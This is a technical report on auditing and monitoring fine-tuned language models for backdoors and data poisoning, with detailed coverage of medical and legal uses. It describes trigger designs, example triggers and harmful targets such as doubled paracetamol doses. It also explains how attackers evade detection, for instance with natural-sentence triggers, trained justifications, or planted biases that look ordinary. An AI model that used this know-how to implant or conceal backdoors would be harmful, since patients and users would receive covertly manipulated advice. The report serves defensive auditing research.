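Even if the base model is clean, a backdoor may be a small part of what fine-tuning changed. Suppose a company teaches a model medicine, a house style and three new languages, and the 30 strongest patterns in a matrix all come from this training. A method that keeps only the top 20 would discard a backdoor ranked 31st. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such models, because between 20 and 50 per cent of their training examples were poisoned.

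How often something occurs in the training data doesn't reliably predict how clearly it shows in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan found three directions in OLMo that concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although such prompts made up only about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. They found none for political content, which made up between 1.74 and 3.74 per cent. A rare backdoor could therefore show clearly in the weights, but an auditor can't rely on that.

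The best remedy is to compare the suspect model with a matched clean fine-tune as well as with the base. The suspect and the clean fine-tune share most of the legitimate change, so it largely cancels. The auditor needs several clean fine-tunes, because they also differ from each other. An organisation that trained the suspect can make them. A customer who doesn't know the training recipe can only approximate them, though Khilar found that the clean models needn't be trained on the same task.

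### Microsoft's advice on edited weights

Microsoft has warned that someone with access to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor by editing them directly, without any training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company recommends comparing every checkpoint, or saved version of a model, with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights broadly, while the edits Microsoft studied make large changes to a few groups of weights, so they should stand out in this comparison. The company also reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits, but that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

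Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects to the advice to use AI agents as auditors. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who planned for them. This is a fair criticism of the agents, but comparing the weights takes little effort and is worth doing on every update. If the supplier claims that nothing has changed, every weight should be identical, and any difference is enough to reject the file. If the supplier did fine-tune the model, the absence of large, concentrated edits is only weak evidence against a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because such training also changes the weights broadly.

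## Checking single answers while the model is in use

An audit can miss a backdoor because nobody types the trigger during the tests. If someone types it once the model is in use, the operator has a triggered input and the model's answer to it, which the auditor lacked. A check on each answer can look for abnormalities without having to guess the trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) adds that such monitoring matters most for models that change often, since an audit covers only the version the auditor examined.

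An operator who has the base model can check single answers using Zhong and Raghunathan's weight differences. The checks below need less access, and users can run some of them too, which matters because the operator may have planted the backdoor. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rare triggers that an attacker types from common words, such as a politician's name, that ordinary users type without knowing their effect. In the second case, the users are the victims and may have to run the check themselves.

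### Odd words in the input

An early method, ONION (2021), deletes odd words from the input before the model answers. It measures oddness by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of m tokens,

PPL = P(w₁ … w_m)^(−1/m),

where P is the probability of the whole text. ONION leaves out each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity with a small model such as GPT-2, and permanently deletes any word whose removal lowers it by more than a set amount. A meaningless string in the middle of a film review stands out clearly.

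A trigger that is a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, as *RAP* (2021) explains. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) tested this on a backdoored model that classified film reviews, with ONION set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary reviews. About 49 per cent of attacks got through when the trigger was a rare string, and all of them did when it was a sentence about shopping with friends. A trigger topic such as Joe Biden is even harder to filter out, because his name isn't unusual and the request makes no sense without it.

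ONION can also damage clean inputs. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Chain-of-Scrutiny* that it mistakes specialist terms for triggers. For example, it might delete the name of a drug from a patient note.

### Runs of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard examines the output instead. Like BAIT, it depends on a target sentence with fixed wording, which the model trains on far more often than any ordinary answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, 10 per cent of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, and training makes three passes through the data. The model therefore trains on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times. It learns the sentence so well that, once it begins generating the sentence, it gives every following token a probability close to 1.

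ConfGuard reads the probability of each token as the model produces it. A counter goes up by one when the probability exceeds 0.99 and returns to zero when it doesn't. ConfGuard stops the answer when the counter reaches ten. An ordinary answer usually contains points where the sentence could continue in several ways, and these reset the counter. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an ordinary answer has runs of four, one and three tokens above 0.99, while the triggered answer reaches ten.

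The table gives the average detection rate and false positive rate over five kinds of trigger, including rare strings, a sentence structure and literary styles. The target output was a fixed command to download and run a program.

| Model | Social questions | Open chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.79% / 9.42% | 99.66% / 3.79% | 97.74% / 8.74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.43% / 1.65% | 99.30% / 5.27% | 97.00% / 7.77% |
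| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.69% / 1.44% | 98.79% / 6.02% | 94.06% / 18.58% |

The detection rates are very high, and the check added only 0.02 seconds to an answer that took 5.42 seconds. The false positive rates are less reassuring than the paper suggests when it calls them negligible in most cases. In open chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, they ranged from about 3 to 7 per cent across all the models, triggers and targets. In one setting with common-sense questions, the rate was 60.12 per cent.

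The rule's sensitivity to formulaic text probably explains some of this variation. If 60 per cent of a model's tokens exceed the threshold, independently of each other, the chance that any particular ten in a row all exceed it is about 0.6 per cent. If 80 per cent exceed it, the chance is nearly 11 per cent. A model that often quotes a statute or repeats a standard disclaimer could therefore cause many false alarms. An operator should measure the false-alarm rate on the model's own traffic before choosing a threshold.

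ConfGuard needs fixed wording, so it would miss the capital-cities backdoor and one that criticises Joe Biden in different words each time. In the fuller 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also report that detection on the common-sense questions was weaker at low poison fractions and approached 100 per cent only at a poison fraction of about 15 per cent. If the system displays each word as the model writes it, the user will have seen most of a short malicious link before the counter reaches ten.

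Many operators already speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* monitors the acceptance rate, a signal that doesn't depend on fixed wording. A clean draft model doesn't predict the target behaviour, so the rate changes when a trigger appears. The check adds no model computation, but it needs a draft model without the same backdoor. If the backdoor changes only one token, such as "Lima" to "Quito", the rejection might also be hard to tell from ordinary disagreement between the models.

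The amount of ordinary disagreement depends on the task. Wang and colleagues tested CleanGen, an older method that compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean helper model. On Llama, its average false positive rate was 2.38 per cent in open chat and 54.35 per cent on common-sense questions. They attribute the higher rate to differences in the two models' size and fine-tuning.

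### Rewording the question

A trigger made of exact words may disappear when another model rewords the input. If someone starts a question to the capital-cities model with "Quartz ledger:" and suggests that Peru's capital is Quito, a paraphrase would probably drop the strange opening. The model would then answer "Quito" to the original and "Lima" to the paraphrase, and a program could flag the disagreement.

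Yang and colleagues tested part of this idea on their poisoned medical models. They had GPT-4o reword the prompts and measured the change in attack success rate, as their paper defines it.

| Model | Average change, attack trained on the original prompts | Average change, attack trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −42.65% | −10.46% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −16.87% | +1.08% |

Yang and colleagues propose comparing the answers to the original and reworded prompts, but they don't report how many bad or good answers this would flag, so these figures are not detection rates. Their models also have no secret phrase for a paraphrase to remove. All the training examples for a task used the same instruction, so the models may have tied the bad advice partly to the instruction's wording. That would explain why training on paraphrases made the attack much harder to disrupt.

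More paraphrases catch more triggers but also raise more false alarms. Suppose one paraphrase removes the trigger half the time and changes a clean model's answer 4 per cent of the time. If the paraphrases act independently, three of them would expose seven in eight triggered answers, but they would also flag about 11.5 per cent of clean ones. Clinical judgements are especially likely to flip, because for many patients it is reasonable either to order a scan or not to. Each extra paraphrase and answer also costs the operator money.

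The paraphrase check fails when the trigger is part of the meaning. A faithful paraphrase of a question about Joe Biden is still about Joe Biden, and a reworded patient note still gives the patient's age. The model would show the target behaviour both times, and the program would treat the matching answers as evidence that no backdoor was triggered.

Having a language model read only the answers is no substitute. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was less than 1 per cent accurate at telling clean medical answers from malicious ones. Random guessing between two equally common options would score 50 per cent, so the figure may be the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 recognised. Either way, the poisoned models justify their advice well enough that it is hard to identify as malicious from the text alone.

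### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

A trigger may teach the model a shortcut to an answer without teaching it any reasons for that answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny tries to expose the gap by asking the question again, with a worked example that shows the model how to reason. The example first explains a question, then assesses every option and only then chooses one. A judge, GPT-4 in the experiments, flags the original answer if

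- the new answer is different;
- the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule;
- the reasoning contradicts the original answer.

In one test, a backdoored model had to say what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. Its reasoning supported distance, but it chose size because that was option C, the answer the trigger required.

When tested on GPT-4, Chain-of-Scrutiny detected 86 per cent of triggered inputs on a broad set of exam questions, with a false positive rate of 19 per cent. On school science questions, the figures were 95 and 3 per cent. On algebra word problems, the false positive rate was between 57 and 77 per cent for all four models tested. Li and colleagues attribute this to models often making mistakes in such problems and changing their answers when they reason, even without a trigger. They suggest dropping the comparison between the original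 and reasoned answers, which would lower both the false positive rate and the detection rate. They consider the missed cases harmless because the reasoned answer is correct, but this is true only if the user receives that answer instead of the original one.

All of these models received their "backdoor" as an instruction in the prompt, not through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues leave trained backdoors to future work and warn that small models may reason too poorly for the method to work. Liu and Zou later tested an adapted version on two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. In 36 of 40 settings, it missed more than 88 per cent of the attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many answers received the same score, so the strict cut-off flagged almost nothing. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, ranged from 0.25 to 0.92 and was often close to random guessing.

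An attacker can also supply plausible reasoning for the model's answer. When Li and colleagues included such reasoning in the malicious prompt, detection fell to between 38 and 77 per cent. Yang and colleagues' medical models learned justifications along with the bad advice, so their reasoning may agree with their answers.

### Explanations that do not fit the input

Liu and Zou developed a check for models that sort texts into fixed categories and give a short reason. It asks whether the reason has anything to do with the text. For an input x, their score, Groundedness Drift, is

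D(x) = 1 − max(G_words, G_clause),

where G_words is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input, and G_clause is the reason's greatest similarity to any one clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. Suppose a review complains that the plot drags and the jokes fall flat. If the model labels it negative because "the jokes fall flat", every content word comes from the review and D is 0. If a trigger makes the model call it positive, it might write "a charming, warm-hearted comedy", which shares no words with the review and has a D of 1.

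The operator sets a separate threshold for each label, using 256 ordinary inputs known to contain no triggers. Liu and Zou aimed for a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and the actual rate never exceeded 3.7 per cent. They tested two models, five datasets and four kinds of trigger, with a poison fraction of 10 per cent. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2 per cent of triggered inputs produced the attacker's label and passed the check. The three exceptions were all Qwen models that classified news articles. In the worst case, with a natural sentence as the trigger, about half of the attacks passed. The same trigger almost never passed the check in the Mistral model, so the result depends on the explanations a particular model produces.

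#### When the attacker trains the explanation too

Liu and Zou then trained the Qwen news models to give both the wrong label and a reason that fitted the article. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, between 69 and 92 per cent of attacks passed Groundedness Drift. They therefore added a second stage for inputs that pass the first. The model must quote up to two passages that support its label. The program then has it classify the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate pieces of the article such as the title and opening sentence. If the label depends on the whole article but not on its parts, something in the article may be acting as a trigger.

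This helped, but 46 to 63 per cent of attacks still passed at a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and 43 to 51 per cent still passed at a rate of 20 per cent. The procedure also takes up to 12 model calls per input, and averaged about nine for ordinary articles.

A basic weakness is that the suspect model checks its own labels. It may quote the sentence that contains the trigger. When the program asks it to classify that quote, the trigger works again and the model confirms its label. A trusted second model could judge the quotes instead, but this would take extra compute. An operator with a trusted model could also compare its labels directly with the suspect model's.

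Groundedness is a poor test for some backdoors even if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. When the capital-cities model agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito, it takes the wrong city from the question, which doesn't mention the correct answer, Lima. A poisoned medical model can likewise cite a patient's real illness as a reason to refuse a vaccine.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Even a low false positive rate creates a lot of work in a busy system. At 10,000 answers a day, a rate of 1 per cent, which is lower than most of the published rates, yields about 100 false alarms. At five minutes each, these take one person more than eight hours to review. If the backdoor is triggered once a day and the check catches 90 per cent of triggered answers, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

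| Check and setting | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift, highest rate in the main tests | 3.7% | 370 |
| ConfGuard, Llama in open chat | 5.27% | 527 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny, GPT-4 on exam questions | 19% | 1,900 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny, GPT-4 on algebra problems | 57% | 5,700 |

An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but needs enough ordinary traffic to set it accurately. With 256 examples, a threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends on the two or three highest scores. A second check on the flagged answers also reduces false alarms. If it removes 90 per cent of them, 100 false alarms become 10, but if it detects only half of the triggered answers, it also removes half of the real alarms.

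The reviewers need two skills. Someone who knows the subject, such as a pharmacist or a lawyer, decides whether the answer is wrong. If it is, someone who can run paired tests on the model finds out whether a trigger caused the error. The second job takes much less time overall because it arises only for wrong answers. Mixing a few known bad answers into the queue would be sensible, because a reviewer who has dismissed 99 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one.

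While a flagged answer awaits review, the system should act according to how much harm a delay could do. If the model is about to run a command or send money, the system should stop the action until a person approves it. For an ordinary question, it can substitute an answer from an older model that the operator trusts. If someone asks an urgent question about medication, it should refer them to a clinician immediately. The system should not permanently block every flagged answer. Liu and Zou warn that automatic blocking could suppress harmless speech or deny people a service, and they recommend human review, a way to appeal and regular recalibration. They also advise restricting access to the scores, which an attacker could use to learn how to evade the check.

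A confirmed alarm gives the auditor an input that triggers the backdoor. The operator should take the model out of use and save the whole conversation, including any system prompt. The auditor can then remove one part of the input at a time and rerun the model. If removing "Quartz ledger:" changes the answer from "Quito" to "Lima", for example, the auditor has found the trigger.

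## Designing tests for medical and legal models

An operator who has a triggered input can find the trigger by removing parts of it, but an auditor working before release has to construct that input first. Trying every token in the vocabulary takes millions of model calls and mostly works for one-word triggers. But a model for hospitals or law firms will receive fairly predictable text, so the auditor can list the names, headings and dates in it that an attacker might have chosen as triggers. The auditor can then test realistic cases with and without each candidate to see whether adding it makes the model's advice harmful.

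The auditor starts by deciding which harmful decisions to look for, because that determines which cases to write and which specialists to hire.

### Choosing the harmful decisions

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples of bad advice that an attacker might want a medical model to give. The model could state double the correct maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which risks liver damage. It could call aspirin safe for all children, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in a child who has had flu or chickenpox. It could also name beta-blockers as the only first-line treatment for high blood pressure, which would benefit a company that sells them.

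Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false medical facts, which they implanted by editing about 1 per cent of a model's weights. The model's perplexity on ordinary text did not change. An edited model has no trigger and repeats the false fact even when the question is reworded, so an auditor only needs to ask about the right subject.

In law, the obvious harms are an invented authority, an omitted precedent and a changed deadline. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that courts have already punished lawyers for citing cases a chatbot made up, and that a drafting agent could also file on the wrong docket or send privileged material to the wrong party. An omitted precedent may be the most attractive to an attacker, because a reader has to know the law well to notice it, while anyone can look up a case that a brief cites.

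The auditor should define each harmful change before running any tests, so that nobody adjusts the definition to fit the results.

| Field | Decision | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Dose | The dose moves outside the range in the hospital's drug guide |
| Medicine | Contraindication | A necessary warning disappears |
| Medicine | Referral | An urgent referral becomes routine or disappears |
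| Law | Invented authority | The answer cites a case that does not exist |
| Law | Omitted precedent | A controlling case that specialists named in advance disappears |
| Law | Deadline | The date no longer follows from the court's rules |

### Listing possible triggers

A trigger is only useful to an attacker if it appears in the right inputs. Some attackers can insert it themselves. The writer of a referral letter could include an odd string, and so could the opposing side in a lawsuit, which writes many of the documents that a law firm's model processes. Other attackers rely on words that ordinary users type. A drug company wanting to displace a rival's product could use the rival's brand name as the trigger, and doctors who typed the name would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

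A first list of 200 features for a hospital's model might look like this.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names | Brand names in place of generic ones | 80 |
| Manufacturers | The company named beside a drug or device | 30 |
| Patient groups | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, housing | 30 |
| Headers | Hospital, department, standard headings from the records software | 30 |
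| Dates | The current year, the months after release | 15 |
| Abbreviations | Short codes that a reader would pass over | 15 |

The list needs exact strings as well as categories. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". With 50 poisoned examples, this citation activated the backdoor every time, and citations of other RFC documents did so in 96 per cent of tests. Removing the section number lowered the rate to 90 per cent, and changing capitals or spacing made no difference. But citations of other authorities in the same format did not activate the backdoor, so an auditor who had tested "citation style" with one of those would have missed it.

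For a legal model, this means testing every series of law reports that the firm often cites. One form of each citation might be enough to detect a backdoor like this one, but others, such as the one in the capital-cities model, have more exact triggers.

### Writing the pairs

To test a drug name, the auditor might write a note saying that the patient takes ibuprofen, and a copy that says Advil instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the recommended dose should not change. The RABBITS dataset, used in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, matches the brand names of 550 common drugs to their generic names and could supply many such pairs.

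Some features of a prompt can change the correct answer. A child's dose differs from an adult's, and a deadline depends on the court. Even a hospital header can matter. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but refers to the right eye in North America. A model may therefore be right to read a prescription differently when the header changes from Leeds to Boston. Specialists should write down the acceptable answers to both versions before they see the model's output, or choose cases where the feature is irrelevant.

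The model also has to handle the case well without the feature, because the auditor can't see a trigger's effect if the answer is already harmful. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 found 80 clinically relevant drug interactions and the standard method found 280. In a test for missing interaction warnings, such a model would omit about 70 per cent of them even without a trigger. The auditor can use a preliminary run to find suitable cases, but should then run both versions of each case again, because a model that was right once by luck may be wrong the next time, with or without the feature.

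Fifty pairs should cover 50 different patients or disputes, because rewordings of one case are not independent tests. Varying where the feature appears also helps, since Petri often failed to trigger Lamerton and Roger's weaker backdoors even when its instructions described the trigger.

### Two hundred features with 50 pairs each

Suppose the auditor runs 50 pairs for each of the 200 features, or 10,000 pairs in all. Suppose also that ordinary variation produces a harmful change in 2 per cent of pairs. A harmless feature will then show one harmful change in 50 on average, and some will show several by luck. The probability of at least k is

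P(X ≥ k) = Σⱼ C(50, j) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 50,

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs out of 50.

| Harmful changes in 50 pairs | Probability for one harmless feature | Expected false flags among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.8% | 15.7 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 5 or more | 0.32% | 0.64 |
| 6 or more | 0.048% | 0.10 |
| 7 or more | 0.006% | 0.01 |

An auditor testing one feature at the usual 5 per cent limit would flag it at four or more harmful changes. Across 200 features, that rule would produce three or four false flags. The correction used for the medical benchmarks lowers the allowed false-flag probability for each feature to 0.05/200, or 0.025 per cent. A threshold of six changes slightly exceeds this limit, so the auditor should flag a feature at seven or more harmful changes in 50. The chance of any false flag across the whole list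 is then about 1.2 per cent.

Suppose one feature on the list is the trigger. With an ASR of 70 per cent, it would produce 35 harmful changes on average, and the chance of fewer than seven is negligible. With an ASR of 10 per cent, it would produce only five on average, and the test would catch it 23 per cent of the time.

Experiments have produced both kinds of backdoor. Hughes and colleagues measured rates of 72 to 82 per cent for backdoors that switched off refusals in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15 per cent for backdoors meant to make Llama-3.1-8B misclassify text. The RFC backdoor's ASR rose from 25 per cent with 15 poisoned examples to 100 per cent with 25, so a backdoor can be weak simply because the attacker supplied too few examples.

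A trigger that is not on the list goes untested, however high its attack success rate. If the auditor thinks the list has a one-in-three chance of containing the trigger, the procedure has at most about a one-in-three chance of finding it, no matter how many pairs the auditor tests per feature.

#### Catching weaker backdoors

More pairs do help with a weak trigger that is on the list. The table applies the same correction for 200 features.

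| Pairs per feature | Total pairs | Flag at | Chance of catching a 10% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 7 | 23% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 9 | 68% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 13 | 97% |

Testing in two rounds requires far fewer pairs. After the first 50 pairs, the auditor keeps every feature with at least three harmful changes. A trigger with an ASR of 10 per cent has an 89 per cent chance of reaching the second round, and about 16 harmless features will reach it too. The auditor then runs 200 new pairs on each remaining feature and flags it if there are 11 or more harmful changes, a threshold that corrects for running about 16 tests. The two rounds together catch the weak trigger 88 per cent of the time and use about 13,200 pairs.

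Some triggers need two features at once, such as a drug name together with a certain hospital. Two hundred features form 19,900 such combinations, and testing each with 50 pairs of cases would take almost a million pairs. The auditor could instead write 10,000 cases that each contain ten randomly chosen features, and compare each case with a plain version. Each combination would occur in about 23 cases. A trigger with an ASR of 70 per cent would cause about 16 harmful changes in those cases, while ordinary variation would cause fewer than one. The cases would be less realistic, and the auditor would have to exclude impossible combinations, such as a newborn with a retirement pension.

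#### If 2 per cent is wrong

The threshold of seven depends heavily on the assumed rate of ordinary variation. If the true rate were 5 per cent, about two harmless features out of 200 would reach the threshold, and if it were 10 per cent, about 46 would. Artsi and colleagues describe clinical studies in which models gave different answers to identical questions, or after small changes in phrasing. The auditor should therefore measure the rate on the model being tested.

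Testers can use placebo pairs to estimate how often answers change harmfully when the two versions differ in a detail that should not matter, such as the room number. Specialists judge the answers in the usual way. Ten harmful changes in 500 placebo pairs would suggest a rate of 2 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 4 per cent. The rate may differ between decisions about doses and decisions about referrals, so each kind of decision needs its own placebo pairs.

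The auditor can also avoid needing an estimate by counting changes in both directions. If a feature has no effect, adding it is as likely to improve an answer as to make it harmful. Twelve harmful changes and no improvements would then have a probability of 1 in 4,096, which just meets the corrected limit. This test would easily detect a backdoor with an ASR of 70 per cent, but one with an ASR of 10 per cent would almost never produce 12 harmful changes in 50 pairs.

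### Specialists who judge the answers

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, show why the judges need to know the subject. They worked with BioGPT, a small medical model, and fine-tuned one version on 65,000 clinical notes about breast cancer. They then altered the models so that, for example, an answer about pain relief recommended mesna instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during certain kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. The models altered by fine-tuning on poisoned examples scored about the same as clean ones on standard measures of fluency and similarity to a reference answer, but an oncologist would notice the wrong drug immediately.

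The researchers call the inserted drug name the "trigger word", but it appears in the answer, so this report treats it as part of the target behaviour. Their test set is a useful example for auditors. With advice from oncologists, they wrote 44 questions about treatment and side effects, then expanded these to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs by allowing for synonyms.

A hospital is unlikely to pay specialists to read all 10,000 pairs in full. A program can extract the drug, dose and referral from each answer and pass on only the pairs in which at least one of these differs. If 8 per cent of pairs differ, the specialists have 800 to read, which takes 40 hours at three minutes per pair. They should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which one came from the version containing the feature. Two specialists should judge each pair independently, and a third can settle disagreements.

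A language model could do more of the judging, but it might have its own backdoor. *BadJudge* (2025) studies backdoors in language models that grade other models' output. If the auditor uses a model to reduce how much people have to read, specialists should check a random sample of the pairs it judged harmless.

When judges miss harmful changes, the effective ASR falls. If they miss one in five, a backdoor with an ASR of 70 per cent has an effective ASR of 56 per cent, which still easily reaches the threshold. For a backdoor with an ASR of 10 per cent, the effective ASR is 8 per cent, and the test becomes even less likely to catch it.

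### Telling a backdoor from ordinary bias

A paired test also reveals biases that nobody planted. Artsi and colleagues describe a study by Omar and colleagues that was in effect a large paired test. The researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 different social and demographic profiles but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was clinically justified when the patient was labelled as LGBTQIA+, and they recommended advanced scans more often when the patient was labelled as having a high income.

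The pattern appeared in both commercial and open models, regardless of size. A shared cause, such as bias in the text that all the models were trained on, is far more likely than nine separate backdoors. Omar and colleagues also reviewed 24 earlier studies, of which 91.7 per cent found measurable demographic bias. An auditor who flags a patient group should therefore expect the cause to be ordinary bias unless other evidence points to a backdoor.

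The best such evidence comes from repeating the flagged test on a matched clean fine-tune. The figures below are invented.

| Feature | Harmful changes in suspect | Harmful changes in clean fine-tune | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is homeless | 14 of 50 | 13 of 50 | Bias from the base model or the ordinary training data |
| One manufacturer's name | 34 of 50 | 1 of 50 | Something specific to the suspect's training |

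The suspect's training data may have contained the link by accident, so the second row does not prove that anyone acted deliberately. The auditor can test similar names and, if the training data is available, search it for the manufacturer's name. If one brand name changes the dose but the generic name and competing brands do not, an accidental cause is less likely.

If nobody can make a clean fine-tune, the base model is a weaker substitute. Either comparison has to use the same cases for both models. A clean model that already handles some of those cases badly has fewer acceptable answers to lose, which can make its bias look smaller than it is.

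An attacker can also plant a bias that looks ordinary. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) did this with older models that label film reviews. When the trigger was the word "powerful" and 1 per cent of the examples were poisoned, the planted bias worked every time in BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset, and accuracy on clean inputs generally fell little. An attacker who did the same to a medical model could choose a bias that clean models already have in a weaker form. A comparison with clean fine-tunes would then show a difference of degree, such as 30 harmful changes instead of 13, and the auditor might never learn whether the bias was deliberate, though patients would get the same bad advice either way.

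### How the tests would work on published medical attacks

#### BadCLM and clinical notes

*BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early medical backdoor of the kind that paired tests should catch most easily. It fine-tuned four models of the BERT family to predict from intensive-care notes whether a patient would die in hospital. These older models choose between two labels and do not write text. The notes came from MIMIC-III, with 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. The backdoored models gave the wrong prediction when a note contained a short string such as "mn" or "cf".

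The clean models had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. On ordinary notes, three of the backdoored models scored within 0.01 of their clean versions, and BioRoberta's score rose from 0.83 to 0.86 with the backdoor. The attack success rate was between 88 and 91 per cent.

Performance on ordinary notes therefore did not usefully indicate the backdoor. With an ASR this high, 50 pairs would be more than enough to expose it if the auditor had listed the string. That is a reason to include short abbreviations, although some of them legitimately affect predictions. For example, "CF" commonly stands for cystic fibrosis, which can change a patient's predicted risk.

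Lyu and colleagues also made two versions of ClinicalBERT, one in which the trigger changed "death" to "alive" and one in which it did the opposite. Both had an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.3 per cent, but the second result is much stronger evidence of a working backdoor. Only 359 of the 3,107 test patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88 per cent of the time. The first version was right 89.5 per cent of the time on ordinary notes and made about 326 errors. If nearly all of those were missed deaths, it would already have predicted "alive" for about nine in ten dying patients without the trigger. The second version's errors could have affected at most 12 per cent of the survivors, so the trigger must have caused most of their "death" predictions. A paired test avoids this ambiguity because it counts only the patients whose prediction changes when the trigger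 is added.

#### BAPLe++ and medical images

Lists of words cannot reveal a trigger in an image. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied four models that match medical images with text descriptions, using three sets of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. The backdoor was in a learned prompt rather than in the models' weights. Hospitals can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the weights frozen and trains a small block of numbers that the model takes as input along with the name of each diagnosis. People share these learned prompts much as they share adapters, and a shared prompt can carry a backdoor.

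The trigger combined a small patch in the corner of the image with noise too faint to see. It made the model choose the attacker's diagnosis for more than 95 per cent of triggered images in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and for 82 and 90.5 per cent in the other two. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most three percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations, and rose in some, but MedCLIP's accuracy on the MIMIC X-rays dropped from 58.5 to 47.2 per cent. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper, so part of these differences may be due to the experimental setup.

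An auditor could list visible marks, such as hospital logos and scanner labels, and add them to images in paired tests, but could not list every possible pattern of faint noise. A test of the corner patch alone might also fail, because the attack trained the noise and the prompt together.

A backdoored prompt can still work when it is moved to a different model. When Khan and colleagues moved backdoored prompts from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack success rate was less than 10 points below that of an attack made for BioMedCLIP itself. The backdoors became much weaker when moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. A hospital should therefore test a shared prompt with the model it will use.

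Khan and colleagues also developed a repair, which trains a new prompt on a few clean images and pushes it away from the suspect prompt. For MedCLIP on COVID X-rays, the attack success rate fell from 99.6 to 5.1 per cent, but in 9 of the 12 combinations it stayed above 30 per cent. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since a model that often misreads X-rays will sometimes choose the attacker's diagnosis anyway. The paper does not give the corresponding rate for a clean prompt. Running each image with and without the trigger would separate ordinary errors from the backdoor's effect.

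#### Alber and colleagues' misinformation

Paired tests cannot detect poison that works without a trigger, because both versions of a case receive the same bad advice. Alber and colleagues tested such poison in a 2025 experiment by adding medical misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of a language model's training data. Artsi and colleagues, summarising the experiment, report that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

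A matched clean fine-tune might not help here, because it would inherit any misinformation the base model learned in pretraining. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4 per cent of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, which gives an attacker many places to plant misinformation.

The auditor needs a reference outside the family of models. Alber and colleagues checked answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, an average of that figure and the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7 per cent, so about four in five flagged answers were harmful. Harmful answers are probably rarer in real use than in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

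The same automated check of an answer's claims could reduce how much the specialists have to read in a paired test. It would be better at catching false statements about what a drug treats than a missing referral, because it checks only what the answer says, not what the model leaves out.

### A proposal for legal models

A search found no published experiments on backdoors in legal language models, so the legal tests described here are a proposal. The closest studies attack legal models through their inputs rather than planting backdoors. *J&H* (2025) inserted false knowledge at each step of a legal argument and found that both general and specialised models were easily misled, especially at the final judgment. *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023) reports that altered inputs sharply reduced the performance of models fine-tuned on legal data. These results suggest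 that legal models without backdoors can change their answers for poor reasons, so placebo pairs are at least as necessary in law as in medicine.

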